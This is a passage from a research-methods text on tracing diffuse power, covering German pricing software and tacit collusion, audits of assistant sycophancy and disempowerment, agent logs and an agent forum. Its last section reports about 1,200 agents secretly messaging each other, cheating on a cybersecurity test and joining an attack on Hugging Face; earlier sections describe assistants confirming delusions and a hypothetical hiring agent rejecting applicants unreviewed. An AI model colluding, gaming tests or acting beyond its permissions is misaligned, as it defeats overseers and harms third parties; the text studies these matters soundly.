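To illustrate with invented figures, suppose researchers initially give the hypothesis about the sales team a 50% chance of being true. They put the chance that the team knew about the default at 95% if the hypothesis is true and 60% if it is false. Learning that the team knew raises the probability of the hypothesis to 61%, while learning that it did not know lowers it to 11%. They put the chance of finding an incriminating email at 20% if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. Finding one raises the probability from 50% to 95%, but finding none lowers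 it only to 45%.

Collier's addendum also warns that rival explanations can be true at the same time. For instance, a shared supplier might strengthen an effect that users' demand started, so evidence for one explanation does not always count against the other.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Simulations have shown that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when competitors avoid undercutting each other without an agreement, usually because each expects the others to match any price cut. If programs at separate petrol stations learned this by themselves, drivers would pay more even though nobody had decided they should.

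Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect among petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software reportedly became widely available in 2017. They found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations adopted the software. According to a full draft of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), the team could follow 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018 because German stations must report every price change to a public authority within a minute.

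#### How the team inferred adoption

Stations do not disclose whether they use pricing software, so the team looked for sudden shifts in how often each station changed its price, the average size of those changes, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. For each measure, the team tested every week in a long period as the possible date of a shift and chose the week with the strongest statistical evidence.

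A station counted as an adopter if breaks in at least two of the measures fell within four weeks of each other. This identified 3,323 stations, and more than half of their breaks came in the spring or summer of 2017. After a break in the number of daily price changes, stations went from about 6 changes a day to 9 on average. Their average time to respond to a rival fell from 64 minutes to 54 after a break in that measure.

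Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so comparing them directly with other stations could mislead. The team therefore used an *instrument*, a factor that affects whether a station adopts the software but should not otherwise affect its margins. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted the software. A brand's headquarters may offer training or subsidies for new technology, and it presumably does not base a national decision on conditions at one station.

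#### What happened to margins

The margin here is the pump price minus tax and the wholesale price. It averaged 8.3 cents per litre. The table gives the draft's estimates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from its standard errors.

| Where the software was adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Station with no competitor in its postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
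| Station with at least one competitor | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| One of two stations in a postcode | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both stations in a postcode | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

Where both stations adopted, the increase was about 38%. There was no clear change in the first six months, and the main rise, of 3.9 cents, came after a year or more. Stations in these markets also became 18 percentage points more likely to match a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to match price increases. This pattern fits programs that have learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

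*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the team, describes the version accepted for publication. That version identified adopters from four measures instead of three, dropping the size of price changes and adding responses to crude oil prices and local weather, and classified about 20% of stations as adopters. Their margins rose by about 15%, compared with 9% in the draft, and by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted. Margins therefore rose under both definitions of adoption, though by different amounts on average.

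#### Testing the rivals

An *artefact of measurement* is a serious possibility because the team inferred adoption from prices and had no sales records to confirm it. A station that only reacted to a busier rival might look like an adopter. But 390 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets never had more than one adopter, and excluding about 30 markets where both stations seemed to adopt in the same month did not change the results. The effect also disappeared when the team replaced the instrument with the adoption share of an unrelated brand.

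These checks make a purely statistical accident unlikely. But a headquarters might have told its stations to price differently when it introduced the software, and the instrument could not separate the two changes. The result for markets where both stations adopted comes from only about 100 markets, which partly explains its wide interval.

*Users' own demand* could explain the higher margins if the software simply got better at judging what drivers would pay. In that case, stations without competitors should also have gained. Their average gain was close to zero, but its interval includes the 0.9 cents that other stations gained, so this result is closer to a straw-in-the-wind test than a hoop test. Two-station markets provide better evidence. Better judgement of demand should have helped even a station that adopted the software alone, but the interval there excludes an average rise near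 3.2 cents.

The team also considered whether the programs were simply bad at competing. If so, margins should have been high from the start and perhaps fallen as the programs learned. Instead, margins rose slowly, so this explanation fails a hoop test.

The team could not tell whether the stations had a *shared supplier*, because it did not know which program any station used. A trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from a2i Systems, a Danish company, had been available in Germany since that summer, but a2i told the team that it had never been active there. Harrington (2024) writes that a2i's software "was widely adopted in Germany" and cites the study for its effects, but the study does not show that German stations used a2i's software.

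The distinction matters because a vendor that served both stations could pool their data or give them the same pricing rule, an arrangement competition lawyers call *hub-and-spoke* collusion. The year's delay fits two programs that learned separately, but it would also fit one vendor's program that took a year to learn. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software. A rise in margins only where both stations used the same program would support the shared-supplier explanation. An equal rise where they used unconnected programs would rule it out as a general explanation.

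Price data alone also cannot rule out a *concealed holder*. The team knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software companies, but it had used public data, not their internal documents. It found similar results for pairs of stations belonging to different brands, so the effect was not just one brand raising prices at both of its own stations. Tveito's method might show whether one brand regularly led the increases.

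Repeating the study on current prices would be difficult because the market has changed. According to *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise*, a briefing by the German parliament's research service, stations came to change their prices an average of 22 times a day. A bill then proposed allowing them to raise prices only once a day, at noon. The rule is now in force, and people can report breaches to the cartel office, as SWP's *Wer sanktioniert Spritpreis-Sünder?* (2026) explains.

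### Does finding the owner settle the question?

On one view, most power that seems to have no holder can be traced to the people who own a system or profit from it. The petrol study gives this view some support. Station owners presumably installed the software to earn more, and they could want the result of collusion without planning it. One vendor advertised that its product would help them avoid price wars, and owners can also set a goal or a minimum price.

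Either owner in a two-station market could probably also have ended the effect by giving up the software, since margins were no higher where only one station used it. An owner who knew this would hold power over at least the local effect.

The opposing view is that owning a system doesn't mean being able to foresee or steer what it does. The first station in a market to adopt the software saw no clear change in margins. Margins rose only many months after its competitor had also adopted, so the owner could easily have attributed the rise to the software's skill at predicting demand. Assad and colleagues cite one vendor's estimate that 80 to 90% of owners never change the default settings. It is also uncertain whether giving up the software would have brought margins back down. The study has data on markets before the second station adopted, but not after one had withdrawn, and by then both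 managers might have learned not to cut prices. Similarly, the maker of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor could not withdraw its influence, although he was widely known to have made it.

Tracing ownership is a good way to find people who benefit from an effect and may be able to stop it, but it does not show whether they understood it. In the petrol case, owners probably did not foresee the effect at first. That excuse is weaker now that the team has published its findings, especially for vendors. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets to see whether the programs punish price cuts. A vendor could run the same test, and if it found the effect and left the program unchanged, it would be a holder of that power.

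Even then, regulators might have nobody to prosecute. In most jurisdictions, companies that separately adopt pricing software do not break competition law, because they have not communicated with each other.

### A protocol for combining methods

1. Define the effect, the people it affects and the period. Before collecting data, write down what would confirm and rule out each of the four rivals.
2. Measure the effect with an audit or a natural experiment, and check it with a second measure. If it disappears, stop looking for a holder and report the artefact.
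3. Use the measurements to choose places for fieldwork. In the petrol case, these might be five markets where margins rose sharply after both stations adopted and five where they did not.
4. Trace the route through logs, settings and interviews. Obtain purchase records to find out which organisations share a supplier.
5. List everyone who might hold the power, including owners, suppliers and regulators. Establish what each of them knew, when they learned it, and what it would cost them to change the effect alone. Ask somebody outside the team to suggest missing candidates.
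6. Label each piece of evidence as a hoop test, a smoking gun or a straw in the wind, and explain why. Downgrade it if the explanation depends on a doubtful assumption.
7. If the methods disagree, first check whether they examined the same effect, people and period. Station managers might say that they set prices themselves, for example, while the logs record automatic changes every few minutes. Both could be accurate if the managers set only a minimum price.
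8. If the disagreement remains, report each result separately with its uncertainty, and name the observation that would decide between them. Do not average the results or drop the less convenient one.
9. Name the candidates whom the evidence excludes and those whom nobody could check. "We found no holder among the station owners and brands, but could not examine the software vendors" is more useful than "nobody controls these prices".

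## Studying language-model assistants in everyday use

Researchers could study petrol stations across Germany because the law makes them report their prices. No such record exists of what assistants tell people. Suppose the applicant who ranked 61st asks an assistant whether to try for another planning job or settle for part-time office work. If the assistant nudges thousands of people with career gaps towards office work, it may affect more careers than the default setting did, even though nobody at the company that developed it decided anything about those people.

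When a job applicant asks an assistant for advice, only she and the company that runs the assistant can see the answer. A researcher who asks the same question may get a different answer, because the wording, and sometimes the advice, varies from one reply to the next. If an assistant recommends office work in 30% of its replies, a researcher would have to ask about 100 times to estimate that share to within nine percentage points. Even then, the researcher wouldn't have what the applicant had typed over the previous half-hour, such as how discouraged she felt, which may influence the advice more than the question does.

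Models also change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues report in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that in one week of December 2025, the two models handled only about 0.6% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer assistant. An audit that takes a year from design to publication may describe a model that few people still use.

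### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure whether conversations with Claude leave people with less control over their lives. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions.

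Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the land is only scrub, when endangered species live there. If they care most about conservation, it might lead them to put jobs first. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their view, and they might submit it because they are short of time.

The definition excludes much that people might call a loss of power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use GPS has lost a skill but is not disempowered in this sense. Neither is someone who understands their situation and acts on their values but still cannot get what they want. The applicant could therefore be fully empowered by this definition and still never get an interview. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational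 disempowerment.

It is rarely possible to tell a person's values from a transcript, so the team mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk of a conversation having one of these effects. They compared this to the position of a doctor, who controls prescriptions and much of what patients know about their own health. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, but a doctor who acts in a patient's interests does not disempower them. The team called disempowerment *actualised* only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as the person regretting a message they had sent.

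#### The four stages

The team analysed 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

1. *Screening.* Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%.
2. *Classification.* Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three kinds of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. It then checked the conversations with moderate or severe potential for signs of actualised disempowerment.
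3. *Description.* Opus wrote a short summary of the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. *Clustering.* Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group, so that researchers could study the patterns without reading private conversations.

To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. The second figure is weaker evidence, because a classifier that confused moderate with severe cases would still score well. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the screening stage discarded about 12% of those in which the full classifier found moderate or severe potential.

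#### What the team found

The table gives examples of severe cases from the classification guide, and the rates that Anthropic published in its own summary.

| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
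| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential was much more common in some topics than in others. The paper reports it in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, although the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

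Reality distortion was mostly *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user. In some conversations, Claude responded to stories of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the stories became more elaborate. In others, it wrote messages to users' romantic partners. Users seem to have sent these word for word, and some came back to say they regretted it. The classifier found signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actualised action distortion in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret a message may not return to the same conversation to say so.

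### How many of the flagged cases are real?

At a rate of 0.076%, 1.5 million conversations contain about 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion. A university team with 10,000 conversations would expect about 8 but might find from 3 to 13 by chance, so it could easily miss a doubling of the rate.

Mistakes by the classifier matter even more. Suppose, for illustration, that the true rate is 0.076% and that the classifier has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of real cases, and a *specificity* of 99.9%, meaning that it passes over 99.9% of the other conversations. It would flag 1,026 of the 1,140 real cases, but it would also flag 0.1% of the remaining 1,498,860 conversations, or about 1,499 false alarms. Only about 41% of the 2,525 flagged conversations would be real cases.

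The classifier flagged 0.076% of conversations, but the true rate is unknown. With a specificity of 99.9%, false alarms alone would have come to about 0.1% of conversations, so the real specificity must have been higher. The estimated true rate depends heavily on how much higher. The table shows the rate that each specificity would imply, given the 0.076% flagged and an assumed sensitivity of 90%.

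| Specificity | True rate of severe cases | Flagged cases that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99.93% | 0.007% | 8% |
| 99.95% | 0.029% | 34% |
| 99.99% | 0.073% | 87% |

Fifty labelled conversations are too few to distinguish between these rows. The classifier certainly raised some false alarms. In the second-largest group of conversations it flagged for users treating Claude as an authority, users did the reverse and made Claude call them "Master".

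The easiest remedy is to read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If 82 out of 200 were real cases, the estimated share of real cases among all flagged conversations would be 41%, give or take seven percentage points. A second sample, from conversations the classifier did not flag, would give some idea of what it missed. Privacy rules make this hard with ordinary conversations, but people who click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on Claude.ai share the full text with Anthropic, so the team could begin with those conversations.

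### A rise with several explanations

The team looked for a trend in more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, and a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump.

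The people giving ratings may also have changed. For instance, as models make fewer simple mistakes, users have less reason to report them, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the remaining feedback.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Users as a whole moved towards more complex tasks and longer sentences, but individuals hardly changed their habits. The changes across all users were about three times as large as those within individuals, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. The rise in Anthropic's data could likewise have happened without any existing user becoming more dependent on Claude. Following the same accounts over time would help to settle this, but Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately.

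#### Higher ratings

For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average where people seemed to have acted against their values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. People who don't know that a belief is false have no reason to rate the conversation poorly because of it.

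Training assistants on users' preferences could be a source of diffuse power. Developers train assistants partly on what people say they prefer, so users who each reward a pleasant answer might together make the assistant more sycophantic, though neither they nor the developer intended it. Sharma and colleagues tested one step of this process. They used a *preference model*, which scores replies during training, to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. The preference model therefore did little to discourage such replies, but the test provides no good evidence that it made the problem worse.

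### What transcripts and company data cannot show

Anthropic emphasises that users mostly asked for this kind of help and that Claude gave it without pushing them in any direction. That may be true, but the transcripts cannot show what people would have done without Claude. Someone who asks an assistant to write a break-up message might otherwise have asked a friend, or might never have sent one. Nobody has yet ruled out users' own demand, discussed in the previous section, as the explanation.

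A single transcript also leaves out the user's earlier and later conversations. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In one conversation this might be curiosity, but spread over ten weekly conversations it could be a sign of serious trouble. Similarly, suggesting office work once may do the applicant no harm, but suggesting it every week might lead her to stop applying for planning jobs.

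The study has the usual limits of company-run analysis. Anthropic's models also rated conversations with Anthropic's models, and both may fail to recognize the same kinds of flattery. The team published its prompts, so other companies could apply them to their own assistants. The results are more credible because they did not make Anthropic look especially good.

### Independent evidence

#### Donated histories

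The donated ChatGPT histories collected by Karnam and colleagues cover 300 people over almost three years, so they can show changes that a single week of data cannot. In a typical month before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, about 40% of participants treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once. By mid-2025 this had risen to nearly 70%, although such exchanges made up only about 9% of an average participant's use.

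The team also looked at who directed the conversation. It counted ChatGPT as steering when a reply ended with a follow-up question or a request for information, and as succeeding when the user went along with it. The share of conversations with at least one success rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% after it. This is a large change, but users counted as going along even if they only answered a question such as "How many people are you cooking for?" Conversations also became longer, which gave ChatGPT more chances to succeed at least once. GPT-4o labeled the exchanges, and it agreed with human annotators on 75% of exchanges in a test of this task.

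ChatGPT's use of humanlike language, such as saying it was glad, doubled from about 30% of its messages to about 60%, while participants addressed it as if it were a person in a steady 20 to 30% of theirs. This is better evidence that the software changed than the earlier result. The steady rate among participants fits the Copilot study, in which people's habits were slow to change. A company can change an assistant's behavior for everyone at once by replacing the model, and users may not notice.

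If severe reality distortion were as common in the 138,000 donated conversations as it is in conversations with Claude, they would contain about 105 cases. But a few people might account for most of those cases, so the donated conversations are much better for studying common patterns than rare harms.

#### Companion chatbots

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited how chatbots respond to distressed users. They used about 47,000 messages from conversations with the companion apps Replika and Character.AI and the general-purpose model GPT-4.1. A language model sorted users' messages into five categories, such as distress about an outside event, and chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. The team estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message, using a statistical method that infers which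 replies a chatbot acts as if it prefers. Simply counting replies predicted new conversations almost as well.

GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika mostly asked questions, and Character.AI had no dominant type of response. These differences are hard to interpret because users donated the Replika and Character.AI conversations, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study in which 110 people talked to it weekly for four weeks.

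The change over those four weeks is more informative. When people described inner distress, the chance that GPT-4.1 would ask a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week. It increasingly set limits on the conversation or referred people elsewhere. The mix of categories in users' messages stayed the same, so it does not explain the decline. But the assistant had access to earlier sessions and may have asked less because it already had the information, in which case fewer questions would not mean worse support. A comparison group whose assistant had no memory would have helped to test this.

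### Experiments that changed the assistant

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report a Google DeepMind experiment on assistants' memory. Participants talked to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The team randomly assigned each person an assistant with no personal information, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile based on a questionnaire. The 992 people in the analysis felt closer to the assistant and found it more useful as the days passed, but neither kind of personal information significantly affected these changes.

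Memory may have had subtler effects. When the assistant had memory, people's rate of disclosing personal details grew faster, and in a final task they accepted more of the assistant's plausible suggestions. Both results come from exploratory analyses that the team did not correct for the number of tests, so they need to be replicated.

On the first day, people in the memory group were already less inclined to take the assistant's advice than those in the group without personal information, although the assistant had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this was because they had also given the assistant instructions on how to personalise its replies. The experiment therefore varied the instructions along with the memory. Participants in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but because every group used an assistant, the experiment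 cannot show whether talking to one caused this.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day, while a comparison group had no assistant. The team varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, to make the assistant agree with users, stay neutral or challenge them.

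People who had the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real social lives than those who had the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the version they most wanted to keep using. This agrees with the thumbs-up ratings for Claude, and here the researchers had controlled how the assistant behaved. Because they had instructed it to be sycophantic, their results show what effects sycophancy can have but don't measure how much of it people get from commercial assistants.

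### An audit of career advice

These experiments mostly measured feelings and intentions. To find out whether assistants have power over what people do, researchers would have to follow people's decisions outside the chat. An earlier trial that Akbulut and colleagues cite did some of this. After 20-minute conversations, participants reported following the assistant's advice on health, careers and relationships.

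A sociotechnical audit could test whether assistants lead people with career gaps to lower their career ambitions. Researchers might recruit 2,000 job seekers who have been out of work for at least six months and already ask an assistant for advice. They would ask 400 of them not to use an assistant for career advice and give the other 1,600 a chat page. The page would look the same to everyone, but the researchers would vary three things behind it.

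| What to swap | Versions | What to keep the same | What a difference in decisions would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Two companies' current models | Memory and system prompt | The effect depends on how a company trains its model |
| Memory | None, or summaries of the person's earlier conversations | Model and all instructions | Earlier conversations influence later advice |
| System prompt | Ordinary instructions, or the same with a request to ask about the person's priorities first | Model and memory | The company could alter the effect by editing a few lines |

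Using every combination gives eight groups of 200, so each swap can be tested by comparing 800 people with 800 others. That is enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome. Testing whether memory matters more with one model than with the other would take about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size. The advertisement-swap study gave people content meant for somebody else. Swapping assistants' memories in the same way would reveal private details to strangers, and the assistants would soon stop making sense.

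Researchers should study all groups during the same weeks, using fixed versions of the models where the companies allow it. Every week, they should also send each model the same 50 test questions, asking each question 20 times, to help detect changes the company hasn't announced.

#### Decisions to follow

The main outcome could be whether participants apply for at least one job at their previous level within eight weeks. The researchers could also record how many part-time office jobs participants apply for, whether they consult a friend or careers adviser, and whether they send the assistant's drafts unchanged. Participants could donate confirmation emails from employers, which are more reliable than memory.

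Browsing records would be of limited help. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, linked people's use of assistants to their other web activity in the United States and Britain in February 2026. For the average user, 34% of sessions with an assistant included no other observed browsing or searching. The records did not cover phone apps, so they cannot show whether people acted on what they had read. The researchers work for the company Scrunch AI and do not disclose how many people they tracked.

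To measure actual as well as potential disempowerment, the audit needs evidence of people's values. Participants could rank pay, hours and type of work before their first conversation, and the researchers could compare these rankings with the jobs the participants apply for. Three months later, participants could say which decisions they regret. A mismatch would not prove that the assistant had distorted anything, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

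The audit was too small to measure severe cases. If each of the 1,600 people held 12 conversations, a rate of 0.076% would produce about 15 cases of severe reality distortion, or about two per group. Researchers need company logs to study cases this rare.

#### Where interviews enter

Before the audit, the researchers would interview perhaps 20 job seekers to learn which decisions they take to an assistant. If the researchers found, for example, that people rarely ask which job to apply for but often ask whether a particular advert is worth the effort, they would change the outcomes the audit measures.

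During the audit, a researcher could go through a recent transcript with some participants from each group, including people who ignored the advice. The researcher would ask where each idea came from and what the person would otherwise have done. Afterwards, it would be worth talking to people who dropped out and anyone whose decisions went against the general result.

The researchers should also interview staff at the companies that develop the assistants, to ask who wrote the system prompt and whether anybody had examined the advice given to people with career gaps.

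The audit needs a pilot because people's livelihoods are at stake. Akbulut and colleagues piloted their experiment with 119 people, found that the assistant sometimes made conversations more emotional, and changed its instructions before continuing. In this audit, the researchers should stop using any version that clearly reduces applications.

Suppose that 61% of the people without an assistant apply for a job at their previous level, compared with 52% of those whose assistant has ordinary instructions and 60% of those whose assistant first asks about their priorities. The company could then remove most of the effect by editing its system prompt, and it would hold that power once the researchers told it that it could do this. If both companies' assistants had the same effect, each could change it for its own users, but neither could change the overall pattern alone.

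## Studying agents that act and interact

An assistant's career advice has no effect unless somebody follows it, but an agent can act on its own conclusions. If the logistics company gave the 900 applications to an agent, the agent could choose ten people to interview and draft rejections for the other 890 before the recruiter had read any of the applications. To find out why the agent rejected the applicant with the career gap, a researcher would start with its log.

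### What an agent log contains

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the contents of such a log: the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and their results. If several agents work together, the log may also include their messages to each other. The invented entries below show what a researcher could learn about the rejection from each part.

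| Part of the log | Entry | What a researcher could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Pick the ten best candidates for the planning job." | The recruiter did not define "best" |
| Tool call | Opens the first 50 applications, sorted by the vendor's score | The agent relied on the old ranking |
| Result | 50 applications | The applicant in 61st place was not among them |
| Written reasoning | "The rest score lower, so I can stop here." | A possible reason for stopping |
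| Message to another agent | "Book interviews with these ten and draft rejections for the others." | The second agent never saw the applications |

The career-gap default would still be doing harm here, one step further from anyone who might notice it.

An agent's log can contain everything the model read during the task, while a Wikipedia edit shows what the editor changed but not what they had read. Researchers with access to the same model can also restart it from any point in the log with one thing changed, which is impossible with a human recruiter. But when a group of agents exists for only four days, researchers cannot spend years in it acquiring trace literacy. They also cannot interview an agent about its past in the usual sense, because a model that answers questions about an old log is reading the log, not remembering the events. An agent's written reasoning is also an incomplete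 record, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

The contents of a log depend on the software that records it. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging program that keeps three kinds of record. Operational records cover the functions an agent ran and how long they took, and cognitive records cover its prompts, replies and reasoning. Contextual records cover its dealings with outside systems such as databases. These are useful for checking the other two kinds, because the outside system often keeps its own record of the same event.

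Many logs are less complete. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods on ten criteria. Most methods record individual calls to models and tools, but fewer record an agent's reasoning, its permissions or how its actions connect with those of other agents. Without a record of those connections, a researcher might know how one agent chose ten people and another drafted 890 rejections, but be unable to show that the choice led to the rejections. Some tools fill in missing reasoning by having a model infer it from the agent's inputs and outputs. Researchers should clearly label this inferred reasoning, because the agent didn't write it.

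### Reading thousands of logs

Agents can produce far more text than a research team can read. One response is to automate *grounded theory*, a method from the 1960s in which researchers build categories from the data instead of starting with a list. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated the method with four language-model agents.

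The first agent reads a log and labels each notable incident with a few words, its location and a short quotation. The second groups the labels from a batch of logs into categories. The third compares these with the categories from earlier batches and merges them where it can. These steps repeat until two batches in a row add fewer new categories than a set threshold, a numerical version of the saturation that ethnographers look for. The fourth agent then writes an account of how the categories relate to each other.

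Lu and colleagues tried this on more than 7,500 logs from six collections. In three of these, experts had already classified the agents' failures by hand, and the automated categories covered 74 to 91% of the experts' categories. The automated categories also included patterns missing from the experts' lists, such as agents announcing a change of plan and then not making it. Agreement about individual logs was sometimes weaker, and in one collection the categories covered the experts' explanation of the failure in only 58% of logs. A language model judged all these matches, so the percentages depend partly on its judgments.

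Lu and colleagues warn that categories can inherit the blind spots of the model that codes the logs. They found that different models produced similar categories from the same logs, but the models could all share a blind spot. In the hiring case, a model might label the agent's decision to stop after 50 applications "efficient screening", and a researcher who read only the categories might not question it. Lu and colleagues therefore advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review. They tested the method only on agents working alone, so it may miss patterns that arise between agents.

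A second approach is to propose patterns from a sample and test them on the whole dataset, much as Geiger and Halfaker did with Wikipedia's bots. In *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), some agents read a few logs and suggest hypotheses. Others check each hypothesis against every log and report how often it holds, with references. For example, of 112 failed attempts at exam questions in which an agent had used Python, 94 had code that ran without errors but used the wrong mathematics.

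Experts who used these reports to modify an agent improved its performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for experts who used reports from the best rival system. This is good evidence that the reports describe real faults, because it does not rely on a model to judge the reports. However, the tasks had scores that could show an improvement, and no score exists for how many applications an agent ought to read. A study of power therefore still needs people to check the findings against the logs.

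### Moltbook, a forum for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit. Only AI agents may post, though people can watch. Many of the agents also do other work, such as writing code or managing someone's email, and their *operators*, the people who set them up and run them, let them take part between tasks.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, analysed 122,438 posts from about the first five days. Software sorted the titles of the English posts into 150 topics, which two researchers labelled and grouped into six themes. The themes included agents' identity and consciousness, technical tools, markets and security. Most posts were neutral in tone. The team also mapped who commented on whose posts. Most pairs of agents never interacted, a few agents received much of the attention, and agents seldom replied to those who had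 replied to them.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, instead read posts on Moltbook and similar sites every day for a month. Their counts for Moltbook were 167,963 agents, 23,980 posts and 232,813 comments, presumably from an earlier date than Li's. They also ran their own agents. They saw one agent warn others about a security flaw in a shared instruction file, and within 24 hours another published a tool to check for it. Many agents seemed to have settled on similar ways of storing memories. One person coded the observations, and the paper gives no figures for how common most of these patterns were.

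In both studies, the researchers generally could not see what operators had told their agents to do. A post about consciousness might come from a personality the operator wrote for the agent, a default in the agent's software, the model's training data, or other posts on the site. A person might also have typed it, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some posts may come from human accounts. They also accept that shared defaults could partly explain the similar memory systems. Operators may also have set their agents to visit only occasionally, which could explain the lack of conversation.

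Researchers could ask operators to donate their agents' instructions, memory files and logs, and check whether each agent's posts changed after its operator edited the instructions. They could also run copies of one agent with identical instructions and let only half of them read the forum. If both halves wrote about consciousness equally often, reading the forum would not be the cause.

Operators also decide which matters an agent must refer to them. In a discussion on "when to wake your human", participants settled on the rule that an agent should wake its operator for anything involving money, safety or irreversible steps, and leave everything else until morning. Each operator can change the rule for their own agent, but if thousands of operators copy it from the forum, a norm that nobody set would determine which decisions people leave to agents. A hiring agent following the rule would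 have to judge for itself whether rejecting someone is irreversible.

### Reconstructing the actions of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to leave each other messages. They cooperated to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

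OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 logs with the agents' written reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions. The investigators mainly traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, as Geiger and Ribes had done with Wikipedia's warnings.

The investigators also checked how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their logs accounted for well over 95% of the board's traffic. The logs lacked the times of individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and compared the estimates with 20 exact times from OpenAI.

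Reading the agents' messages together with their reasoning made it possible to distinguish copying from independent invention. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, and its reasoning suggested that it had not seen the first mailbox. Later, another agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote that it would follow the new convention. A count of mailboxes alone would have made this look like a single idea spreading.

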